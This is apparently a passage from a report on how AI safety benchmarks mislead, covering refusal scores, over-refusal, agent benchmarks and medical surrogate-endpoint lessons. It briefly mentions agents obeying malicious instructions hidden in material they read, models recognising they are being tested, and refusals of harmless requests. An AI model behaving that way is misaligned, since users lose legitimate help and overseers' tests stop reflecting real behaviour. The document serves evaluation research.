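Like HarmBench, most safety benchmarks look for kinds of failure that their designers already knew about. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 (81%) test only for known risks, using triggers chosen in advance. Another 33 search for new ways to set off a known kind of failure, for example by automatically rewording prompts. Five test for problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning, such as the tendency of models to do worse on unfamiliar data. Only two look for failures that nobody had anticipated.

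Most of the benchmarks (143, or 68%) also score only one reply to one message. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic objects to relying on such tests because people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually. The tests can miss a model that handles the first message well but fails later in the conversation.

Most safety benchmarks also leave out severity. 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that pass or fail, so an insult and a working recipe for a nerve agent can each count as one failure. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. In the other 22, the levels come from the creators' judgement or a language model's labels, or have no stated basis.

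A benchmark without severity levels still weights harms by the number of questions it has on each. HarmBench has 100 items on copyright and 56 on chemical or biological harm. A model that failed all 156 could improve its overall score by 25 percentage points if it stopped reciting copyrighted text, but by only 14 if it refused every request about chemical or biological harm.

Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative rather than precise. The counts cover benchmarks for bias and privacy as well as dangerous requests, and the sample isn't random, because the researchers stopped collecting when new examples no longer revealed new patterns. The true share of single-turn tests could easily be 60% or 75%, but it is much less likely that most benchmarks grade severity and the review missed them.

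### Correcting for how often people ask

The prevalence correction described earlier in this report deals with one of these gaps. Yu and colleagues write it as:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku for four categories of request. The table below shows their figures converted to unrefused requests per 100,000 queries, alongside a recalculation from their reported refusal rates and prevalences.

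| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Published result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 120 | 901 |

The first two rows agree, but the last two don't. For violence, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, or 153 per 100,000. For sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 0.0090, or 901 per 100,000. Swapping the two prevalences gives almost exactly the published results (0.194 × 0.0593 = 0.0115 and 0.152 × 0.0079 = 0.0012), so they were probably switched by mistake, either in the table or in the calculation.

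The conclusion depends on which one they swapped. If the prevalences in the table are right, unrefused requests for sexual content are about six times as common as those for violence. If the published results are right, violence is almost ten times as common as sexual content, and a developer using the table to set priorities would wrongly put sexual content ahead of violence. Either way, they are right that refusal rates all lying between 80% and 98% can conceal differences of several hundredfold in how often a model answers.

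The prevalences come from WildChat, whose users agreed to let researchers collect their conversations. People planning a crime may be less likely to agree to that, and a coding assistant or a children's tutor would receive a very different mix of requests.

Even if the prevalences were exact, the formula would leave out severity. Using the recalculated figures, the average unrefused self-harm request would have to be about 820 times as harmful as the average unrefused sexual request for the two categories to cause equal total harm. This is quite possible, so the rarest category in the table could be the most important.

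The formula also leaves out what users do with the answer. Depending on how the judge defines a refusal, it may even count a sympathetic reply with a helpline number as a failure, because the model did not refuse.

Yu and colleagues go further in a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. They combine the quality of a model's replies with estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot and how common and severe each problem is. After consulting experts, they convert a clinical severity scale of 0 to 3 into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so a case at level 3 counts ten times as much as one at level 1.

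In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave replies below the "Good" standard 12.5% of the time. With an assumed platform share of 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude, the estimated potential burden of harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model. This estimate is useful for deciding which product to fix first, because fixing the more widely used one would help more teenagers, but it doesn't mean that a teenager is 14 times safer with Claude. It is also not an estimate of how many people came to harm. The language model that marked the replies agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of a sample of 30.

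### One score for several behaviours

A refusal score is easiest to interpret if models have a general tendency to refuse harmful requests and a higher score means a stronger tendency. Stewart and colleagues tested whether this is true with methods from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities and traits.

The analysis began with the four HELM Safety datasets that might plausibly measure such a tendency. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item, so they reveal little about how models differ. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67% under the strict rule, so the rest of the analysis used only that dataset.

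The main tool was item response theory, which examiners use to separate a candidate's ability from a question's difficulty. In its simplest form, the probability that a model passes an item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. If refusal is a single tendency, one θ for each model should be enough to predict its results, but each model needs several if models can be good at refusing one kind of request and bad at refusing another.

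Different versions were fitted to 80% of the results and used to predict the remaining 20%. The errors were measured with log-loss, where lower is better.

| Version | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, simplest form | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, most flexible form | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities (direct, scenario, copyright) | 0.258 | 77% |
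| Seven abilities (by subject) | 0.255 | 77% |

The last column converts each log-loss to a geometric average, which is easier to picture. Three abilities predict the results clearly better than one, even when the single-ability version has an extra parameter for every item. Splitting the items further by subject barely improves the predictions. Versions with two to ten abilities and no preset groups all did about equally well, so there is strong evidence that one ability is too few, but only weak evidence of how many there are.

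Two models can reach the same score in very different ways. Suppose one model refuses all 298 direct and scenario requests but reproduces copyrighted text for all 100 copyright requests. Another refuses every copyright and scenario request but only 99 of the 199 direct ones. Both score 75%. Almost everyone should prefer the first model, except publishers, who would prefer the second.

Stewart and colleagues also compared models from different developers, using 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. If a single tendency explains the results, two models with the same overall ability should do equally well on any given item, whoever built them. But on a handful of items, models with the same overall ability performed differently depending on the developer. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers instead matched models on their ability with the relevant type of request. This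 suggests that averaging over unlike requests caused much of the difference, but the groups are too small to rule out real differences between the companies.

The findings apply to 81 models on one version of a leaderboard, and many of those models are closely related. HELM Safety also never proposed that HarmBench measures a single trait. An average of several behaviours can still be a fair summary for someone who weights them roughly as the benchmark does. But it can't support the claim that one model is safer than another on a particular risk, and release decisions often depend on such claims.

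### How "always unsafe" beat five models

Safety benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or running code, have a similar problem. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four of them using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025:

- R-Judge gives the model records of what other agents did and has it label each one safe or unsafe.
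- InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.
- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks with several steps.

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Of its 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. Labeling every record "unsafe" would therefore give a recall of 100% and a precision of 52.7%, for an F1 of 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1), or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

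F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record as safe. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records, the best result of any model, but its F1 score was only 0.702, barely above that of a program that labels every record unsafe. It missed many unsafe records, and its other scores imply that it caught about 55% of them. On balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, o3-mini scored 0.76 and the "always unsafe" program scored 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians already knew about this weakness of F1, but R-Judge still used it as a headline figure.

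The benchmarks also rank models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks. But it was the worst at recognising safe records on R-Judge, identifying only 4% of them, and among the worst at resisting hidden instructions. Incompetence may partly explain its AgentHarm result. This AgentHarm score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can score as well as one that refuses. Incompetence can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse than the Llama model on a test of scientific knowledge, yet scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm, against Llama's 0.89.

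Some disagreement between agent safety benchmarks is reasonable, since labelling records and resisting hidden instructions are different skills. It becomes a problem when a developer chooses a model based on one "agent safety" score. A higher F1 on R-Judge may also partly reflect general knowledge, since R-Judge's F1 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

An early result from the same audit shows how small samples can mislead. With seven models, those better at clearing safe records seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Comparisons of a few leading models are common in AI, and many of the trade-offs people see in them could be due to chance.

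### When refusing is the failure

A test made up only of harmful requests can't detect over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. A program that refuses everything would be useless, but it would get a perfect score on HarmBench, just as a program that labels every case "unsafe" would have perfect recall on R-Judge.

The harm done by over-refusal depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 queries are harmful. A cautious version refuses 95% of the harmful queries and 1% of the harmless ones, while a stricter version refuses 99% and 5%. The stricter version lets through 10 harmful requests instead of 50, but it turns away 49,950 harmless ones instead of 9,990. That is about 1,000 more harmless requests refused for each additional harmful one. This trade-off might well be worthwhile for help with a biological weapon but would be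 absurd for swearing, yet the refusal rate on harmful requests improves by the same four points in both cases.

Developers have worked for some time to reduce unnecessary refusals. Anthropic reported a 45% reduction with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, by training it to respond helpfully and safely to ambiguous prompts. Outside testers have also begun to score models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that covers both, combining four public evaluations with a new set of adversarial tests. Readers still need the two error rates separately, because one combined number can't show whether a model answers too many harmful requests or refuses too many harmless ones.

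Refusing some requests causes harm. According to Ryan, Anthropic's guidance from November 2026 gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. It would do well on a refusal test but would offer no support and would not direct anyone to people who could help. Anthropic therefore counts turning away a user in crisis as a failure. For biology and cybersecurity, the guidance similarly recommends that models help with legitimate work while withholding operational details that could enable an attack.

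Anthropic treats a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing with a given input. Some inputs are innocent questions that could still lead to harm, such as what dose of a drug to take. A refusal could leave the person guessing, and a careless answer could poison them. The right response is an accurate dose with the relevant warnings, so a judge has to check the content of the answer.

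Tests of this kind have found failures that a refusal rate would miss. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. In August 2026, Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published a larger study of 14 behaviours in more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. The conversations averaged about 20 messages each. Newer models responded much better than older ones when the crisis was obvious, but they still sometimes responded poorly in less clear cases, such as role-play and creative writing about suicide. Developers may have concentrated on the cases that simple tests covered, or the obvious cases may be easier.

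Anthropic's main remedy is to measure both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Anthropic does this in its own tests on self-harm by separating clearly concerning requests, harmless ones such as questions about suicide prevention research, and ambiguous ones. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a $5 million grant programme, adds more detail. Evaluators should:

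- define a pass and a fail before testing, with help from clinical experts;
- include cases of different severity and report them separately;
- use conversations in which the risk escalates or the context changes;
- score each aspect of a reply separately;
- compare automatic marking with human experts and publish how often they agree;
- avoid having a model mark itself or its relatives.

The guidance also suggests at least 100 items for complex conversations and 1,000 for simple ones. These are modest sample sizes. If a model fails 5 of 100 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate is about 2% to 11%. If it fails 50 of 1,000, the interval is about 4% to 6.5%. With only 100 conversations, a developer couldn't reliably distinguish a model that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 8%, which is why Anthropic also wants evaluators to report uncertainty.

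These remedies would make a score more meaningful, but they also cost more because clinicians have to write the cases and check the marking, and long conversations take more computing than single questions. Experts will sometimes disagree about the best reply to a person in distress, so the results may be harder to quantify than refusals. These tests also assess only the model's replies, so they don't show whether real users got help.

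### What benchmarks are good for

A fixed list of prompts takes little enough compute that a developer can run it on every new version of a model, including the many it never releases. It is also fairly safe to run, because a benchmark that only collects text doesn't carry the risk of giving a model internet access. Ryan reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models such access, after incidents of its own.

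Benchmarks are also repeatable if testers keep the prompts, settings and judge the same. This makes them good at catching regressions, which are things a model used to do properly but no longer does. If last month's version refused 380 of 400 requests and this month's refuses 340, the drop is very unlikely to be chance, and the developer can examine the new failures before anyone outside the company encounters them. For example, when OpenAI identifies a failure in a model, it often builds a fixed set of tasks around it and reruns them on later models.

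Unlike a claim about real harm, this use doesn't require the score to match the rate of failure in real use or to measure a single trait. Even a saturated benchmark will do, since a model that drops from 94% to 80% on an easy test has probably got worse at something. Developers do need to keep the prompts out of training, or Goodhart's law will apply and the score will stay high even if the model gets worse.

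Benchmark scores also give some information about how models behave outside the test. OpenAI found that models with better scores on an evaluation tended to behave better in production, although rates differed between the evaluation and production, and some models showed signs of recognising that they were being tested. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, after adjusting for general knowledge. The sample was only 19 models and the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, but a lack of correlation would have been worrying because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

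A bad score is usually stronger evidence than a good one. If a model gives clear instructions for making a nerve agent in a test, the developer knows it can do so and has something definite to fix. Even if a model refuses all 400 requests on a list, a user may find another wording that works.

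## When can a proxy stand in for the outcome?

A fixed set of prompts can show that a model has got worse at something. Developers often also want to use a score to predict whether a change to a model will reduce harm, without waiting to count the harm. A proxy used this way is a surrogate. Medical researchers have used surrogates, called surrogate endpoints, for decades because trials that wait for patients to die or recover are slow and expensive. Some of these surrogates turned out to be badly misleading.

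### The CAST trial

Some heart attack survivors develop extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. This irregular rhythm, or arrhythmia, is associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications, according to *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996). Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to think the drugs would save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for severe arrhythmias, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had yet shown that they reduced deaths.

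The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. It recruited people who had had a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed entered the main trial. By 30 March 1989, 1,727 of the 2,309 recruits had done so. The researchers randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo. This design favoured the drugs because it excluded everyone whose arrhythmia had not responded.

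After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) puts the relative risk of death at 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The researchers stopped giving both drugs early. Journal Watch (1991) reports the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 people treated. Later results showed that moricizine also increased the risk of death.

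Cholesterol has a more mixed record as a proxy, since treatments that lower it have not consistently reduced total deaths. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial, another drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

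Fleming and DeMets describe four ways a surrogate can fail. A chatbot's refusal rate could fail in each of these ways if a developer used it as a surrogate for fraud losses.

| Why the surrogate fails | Invented example |
|---|---|
| It goes with the outcome but isn't one of its causes | Cautious companies have chatbots that refuse more and customers who commit less fraud, so refusals and fraud are linked only through the kind of company |
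| The change affects only one of several routes to the outcome | The chatbot stops writing scam letters but still writes scripts for scam phone calls |
| The change works by a route the surrogate misses | The developer closes fraudsters' accounts, so fraud falls while the refusal rate stays the same |
| The change has other effects of its own | The new version refuses more often, but writes more convincing letters when it does answer |

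They consider the last of these the most important.

### The Prentice criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates in the same year as the first CAST results. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989), he requires the surrogate to capture the whole relationship between the treatment and the outcome. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, the criterion is:

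P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S), also written Y ⊥ T | S

Prentice's own version uses death rates over time and the surrogate's whole history up to each moment, but the idea is the same. He also requires the surrogate to help predict the outcome.

To see why the criterion works, we can split the chance of the outcome under a treatment by the value of the surrogate:

P(Y | T) = Σ P(Y | S = s) × P(S = s | T)

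The treatment appears only in the last term, so if it doesn't change the surrogate, it can't change the outcome. A trial that finds no effect on the surrogate is therefore evidence of no effect on the outcome.

For the extra heartbeats, the criterion would mean that a patient with two extra beats an hour faced the same risk of death whether a drug had lowered the count or it was low without one. If that were true, and fewer extra beats meant a lower risk, the drugs would have reduced deaths. Deaths more than doubled, so the criterion can't have held.

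Whether a surrogate meets the criterion depends on the treatments being compared. In Prentice's example, smoking could be a surrogate for lung cancer in a comparison of education programmes, which work by getting people to smoke less, but it would be useless in a trial of a pill that protects smokers' lungs. Similarly, a refusal rate might be a fair surrogate for comparing two ways of training a model to refuse, but a poor one for comparing refusal training with identity checks on new customers.

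The criterion also concerns whole groups. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical treatment that meets the criterion, makes nobody's surrogate worse, and raises the share of people with a good outcome by three percentage points. But 23.5% of people do worse with the treatment than they would without it.

### When the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

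The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate, and better surrogate values go with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Suppose untreated patients average 10 extra heartbeats an hour, and each adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk of death, for an average risk of 3%. A drug cuts the average to two extra beats but also makes the heart more fragile, so each remaining extra beat adds four points and the average risk rises to 8%. In both groups, risk is exactly proportional to the number of extra beats. In *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, Baker and Kramer (2003) graph a similar example to show that even a perfect correlation within each group can lead to the wrong conclusion about a treatment.

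The drug in that example does direct damage, but the paradox can also occur when a treatment acts only through the surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an invented example, based on the heart drugs, with two kinds of patient whom doctors can't tell apart. The table converts the example's probabilities into numbers per 1,000 patients.

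| | Arrhythmia suppressed, without drug | Arrhythmia suppressed, with drug | Survivors, without drug | Survivors, with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 vulnerable patients | 294 | 237 | 288 | 232 |
| 700 robust patients | 14 | 693 | 686 | 693 |
| All 1,000 | 308 | 930 | 974 | 925 |

The drug triples the number of patients whose arrhythmia is suppressed, and suppression is good for patients on average, but 49 more people die. Vulnerable patients nearly always die if their arrhythmia continues, and the drug makes suppression less common among them. The increase in suppression is among robust patients, almost all of whom would have survived anyway.

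Checking the Prentice criterion would have revealed this problem. Among patients whose arrhythmia continues, about 97% survive without the drug and about 10% survive with it, so the drug affects survival even when the surrogate is the same. But this check requires recording deaths, which people use surrogates to avoid.

Yin and colleagues offer a partial solution for treatments that act only through the surrogate. The paradox can't occur if the surrogate's own effect on the outcome is large enough, and researchers can calculate the size needed from data on untreated patients and the surrogate results of treated ones. In this example, suppression improves survival by 30 percentage points, but ruling out the paradox would require an improvement of more than 37.

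A safeguard could fail in the same way. Suppose most people who ask a chatbot about weapons are curious teenagers, and a few are skilled attackers. A new filter might stop nearly all the teenagers but be slightly easier for an expert to bypass than the old one. It would greatly improve the refusal rate while making an attack more likely.

### From patients to product changes

Medical statisticians also test a surrogate by collecting many past trials and checking whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. If so, they can use the surrogate result in a new trial to predict the outcome. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this approach, called trial-level surrogacy, to AI evaluations.

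Schultzberg works at Spotify. The paper is about product outcomes such as engagement, revenue and the share of customer problems solved, and it does not measure any safety harm. It examines whether a better evaluation score is enough for a company to release a change to a prompt, a ranking method or a model. The alternative is an A/B test, in which the company randomly gives some users the new version and compares their results with everyone else's.

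The paper separates four claims that people might make when they call an evaluation valid.

| Level | Usual evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Output | An automatic judge agrees with people about individual answers | The marking is accurate |
| Cross-system | A benchmark ranks different models as people would | The benchmark can compare models |
| Unit | Researchers measure both the score and the outcome for each user in an experiment | A treatment affects the outcome only through the score (the Prentice criterion) |
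| Trial | Across many past changes, the effect on the score predicts the effect on the outcome | A better score can justify a release |

Most checks on evaluations concern the first two levels. Anthropic, for instance, recommends comparing automatic marking with clinical experts' judgments, which is an output-level check. The third level is hard to test for an ordinary benchmark, because the benchmark scores answers to test prompts while the outcome happens to real users.

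Success at the third level doesn't guarantee success at the fourth. Suppose every change a company makes raises its score, and within each experiment the score fully explains how users fare. But a higher score helps users in half of the experiments and hurts them in the rest. The Prentice criterion holds in every experiment, yet a higher score on the next change wouldn't help the company decide whether to release it. A score can also succeed at the fourth level and fail at the third, so a company has to test the fourth claim directly.

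### Ship, kill or test

Schultzberg turns this into a decision rule. X is the change in score the company observes, τ is the true effect on the outcome, and α is the risk of a mistake the company will accept.

- **Ship** the change if P(τ ≤ 0 | X) is at most α, meaning it is unlikely to be useless or harmful.
- **Kill** the change if P(τ > 0 | X) is at most α, meaning it is unlikely to help.
- **Test** everything else in an A/B experiment.

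The paper's main example is an AI agent that answers customers' questions. The evaluation score measures whether each reply solves the problem correctly. The outcome is whether the customer's problem is solved without a handover to a person or another request within seven days. In the paper's invented numbers, an average change raises the score by 0.5 percentage points and the rate of solved problems by 0.05 points. Each additional point in the observed score predicts an increase of about 0.093 points in that rate.

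A score gain of 2.94 points therefore predicts an outcome gain of 0.05 + 0.093 × 2.44, or about 0.28 points. The standard deviation around this prediction is about 0.22 points, so zero is 1.28 standard deviations below it, and 10% of a normal distribution is lower than that. With α at 10%, the company can ship any change that gains at least 2.94 points, and by the same reasoning it kills any change that loses at least 3.02.

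How often the rule saves an experiment depends on R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the score effects explain. It runs from 0 to 1. These are the paper's results for α of 10%:

| R² | Score gain needed to ship | Shipped | Killed | Still need an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

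Even with an excellent surrogate, the company still has to test more than half of its changes. A typical change has a small effect on the outcome, so the company needs an unusually large gain in score to be confident that the effect is positive.

The rule assumes that the effects of changes follow a normal distribution. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes followed a different pattern that the company didn't know about. The estimate of R² was still about right, but 26% of the changes shipped under the rule were useless or harmful, when the rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%.

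### Noise, pooling and biased judges

Companies have to estimate R² from past experiments, and random error in those experiments makes a surrogate look worse than it is. Evaluations use a limited number of test items and A/B tests a limited number of users, so both give noisy results. A measurement's reliability is the share of its total variation that comes from true differences between the changes being tested, rather than from noise.

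In the customer service example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1, for a reliability of 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and the noise adds 0.09, for a reliability of 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the company will observe an R² of about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and it might abandon a good evaluation because its experiments were too small.

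The remedy is to estimate how much of the variation is noise and subtract it. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.13 and the corrected one about 0.53. The corrected estimate was still typically wrong by about 0.17 in either direction.

Mixing different kinds of change can make a useless surrogate look good. Suppose prompt edits have small effects on both the score and the outcome, while new models have large effects on both. Suppose also that within each kind of change, the score doesn't predict the outcome. Plotted together, the two kinds form separate clusters, and a line fitted to all the points slopes steeply. Schultzberg gives a case in which R² is 0 within each kind and 0.81 overall. Comparing benchmarks across very different models is an extreme form of this mistake. Newer models may do better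 on both a safety benchmark and a measure of harm just because they are newer, which doesn't show that the next small gain on the benchmark will reduce harm.

The judge that marks the answers can also be biased towards one version. In the paper's example, a new version is two points better, but the automatic judge is three percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer written in the new version's style, so the measured change is −0.25 points. Adding test items would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

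### The test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. After exclusions, the analysis covered 183 headline changes, each from a separate experiment. A language model scored how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked.

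Clarity explained almost none of the effect on clicks, with a corrected R² of only 0.023. Noise was not a serious problem, since the reliabilities were 0.93 for the scores and 0.74 for the clicks. To ship a headline at a 10% risk, the rule required a gain of 134 points, but the scale only goes up to 100, so the rule sent all 183 changes to an experiment.

This is weak evidence about AI evaluations in general. The changes were to headlines rather than an AI system, and nobody should expect clear headlines to get the most clicks, since a headline that hides the point can tempt people to click. Schultzberg acknowledges the mismatch and uses it to show that the rule is cautious when a precisely measured score has little to do with the outcome. A safety team could choose a similarly poor surrogate where the mismatch is less obvious, for example by using the politeness of refusals as a surrogate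 for fraud.

### Why decisions based on scores need random audits

A surrogate that worked in the past can stop working, and using it to make decisions makes this harder to notice. Before the customer service company adopts the rule, it has an outcome for every change. Afterwards, it runs experiments only on changes with scores between −3.02 and 2.94 points. If changes with very high scores stop helping customers, the company won't learn this from its experiments, and its data would be consistent with any failure rate among the shipped changes.

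Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect this once a company releases changes because they score well. In one of the paper's simulations, gains in true score above two points suddenly stop helping and start doing slight harm. The company considers 150 changes in each period and ships about 19 based on their scores alone. After the shift, about six of those 19 are useless or harmful, three times the promised rate. A statistical monitor on the ordinary experiments detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

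The solution is to run experiments anyway on a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship. When the company audited a random 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four periods. The sample has to be random because managers might otherwise pick changes they already doubted or were proud of, and neither group would be representative of what the company ships.

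The company can run an audit without delaying a release by launching the new version and leaving a small random group of users on the old one for comparison. The English ambulance targets had no equivalent check. An outside body could have followed a random sample of calls reported as meeting the eight-minute target and recorded the true arrival times and what happened to the patients.

### What the method would need for safety

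A developer that wanted to approve safeguards by their scores would first need many comparable past changes. Schultzberg's simulations use between 100 and 400. When the error rate was supposed to stay within 5%, about one dataset in five produced a rule that exceeded that limit with 100 changes, and 6% of datasets did with 400. A developer may adjust its filters often enough to collect 200 examples in a few years. But if it released one new model a month, it would need more than 16 years to collect 200 releases, and adding filter updates to reach that number would mix two kinds of change.

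It would also need a measured effect on harm for each change. The chatbot in the earlier fraud example contributed to 100 frauds a year. Suppose its developer gives half of the users a new safeguard for a year, and such safeguards typically raise or lower fraud by about 10%. The true difference between the two halves would be around five frauds, a variance of 25, and chance would add a variance of about 100 (50 from each half). The reliability of the outcome is therefore 25 ÷ 125, or 0.2. With the other figures from the customer service example, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.1, even if the developer ran a year-long experiment for every safeguard and could see every fraud.

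If fraud were 100 times as common, the same calculation would give a reliability of 0.96. The method is therefore much better suited to frequent harms, and a later section covers the sample sizes that rare ones require. It is also much easier to apply to harms the developer can observe. For example, a company that sells a coding agent could test each change to the agent's safeguards by comparing how often randomly chosen groups of customers, with and without the change, have to restore deleted files.

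Existing safety records are unlikely to be good enough for estimating how well a proxy predicts the outcome. Developers generally try to release only versions that have passed their safety tests, so the versions with the worst scores have no real-world outcomes to study. This can make the proxy look more reliable than it is. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a company had run experiments only on changes with above-average scores. The noise correction then subtracted more variation than the data contained, and the estimated R² was 1 when the true value was 0.6. A company can correct for this if it knows exactly what rule it used to select the changes.

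The developer would also have to measure harm separately from the score. If it uses the same conversations for both, the same random errors will appear in both measurements and look like a real relationship. OpenAI's comparison of predicted and observed rates of misbehaviour is a useful step, but the outcome it measures is the model's behaviour in use, so it can't show whether the predictions hold for injuries or losses.

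Like most safety benchmarks, the ship rule also ignores severity, counting every harmful change as one mistake. A developer could set α much lower for severe harms. At 1%, the formula for the customer service example requires a gain of about 5.4 points, and roughly 98% of changes would still need an experiment. For serious harms, that experiment might be unethical, because it would deliberately expose some users to a version that could injure them.

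Until such data exist, scores can still help developers decide which versions to drop early. Fleming and DeMets say medical researchers can similarly use surrogates to choose which treatments to test in a large trial, but that the trial itself should nearly always measure the clinical outcome. Baker and Kramer are stricter, and say researchers shouldn't draw conclusions from a surrogate even in early trials if correlation is the only evidence for it. For AI safety, the more permissive view is reasonable when a bad score leads a developer to hold a version back, since a mistake usually just delays the release. Developers need stronger evidence to release a version because of a good score.

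For an attack with a biological weapon, developers can't collect 200 measured effects, and nobody would want them to. They have to rely on reasoning about causes instead. The statistician Tyler VanderWeele suggested three questions for judging the danger that a surrogate will mislead, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises. They can be adapted to a safeguard that improves a model's refusal rate on biology:

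- Could the change increase the risk in some way that the score misses? If the new version is also better at planning experiments, it could.
- Could something else explain why better scores have gone with less harm? The models with the best scores might belong to companies that also screen their customers.
- Does the change affect the people who matter for the outcome? A filter that stops students and not trained biologists may do little to prevent an attack.

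The answers depend on judgement, and experts may disagree. But a developer can investigate each question before release, for example by checking whether trained biologists can get round the filter.

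## Do test results predict how a model behaves in use?

A safety score can stand in for a harm only if it predicts how the model will behave in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests give little evidence about this because they cover too few situations, their prompts differ from what users normally type, and models can often recognise them as tests. OpenAI, where the researchers work, published their alternative, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. The developer tests an unreleased model by replaying real conversations with it instead of writing test prompts.

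### How Deployment Simulation works

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, after software has removed details that could identify the users. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another language model, the grader, checks each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
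5. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Harmful requests appear in the sample about as often as in real use, so the forecast, unlike a benchmark score, requires no separate correction for how common they are.

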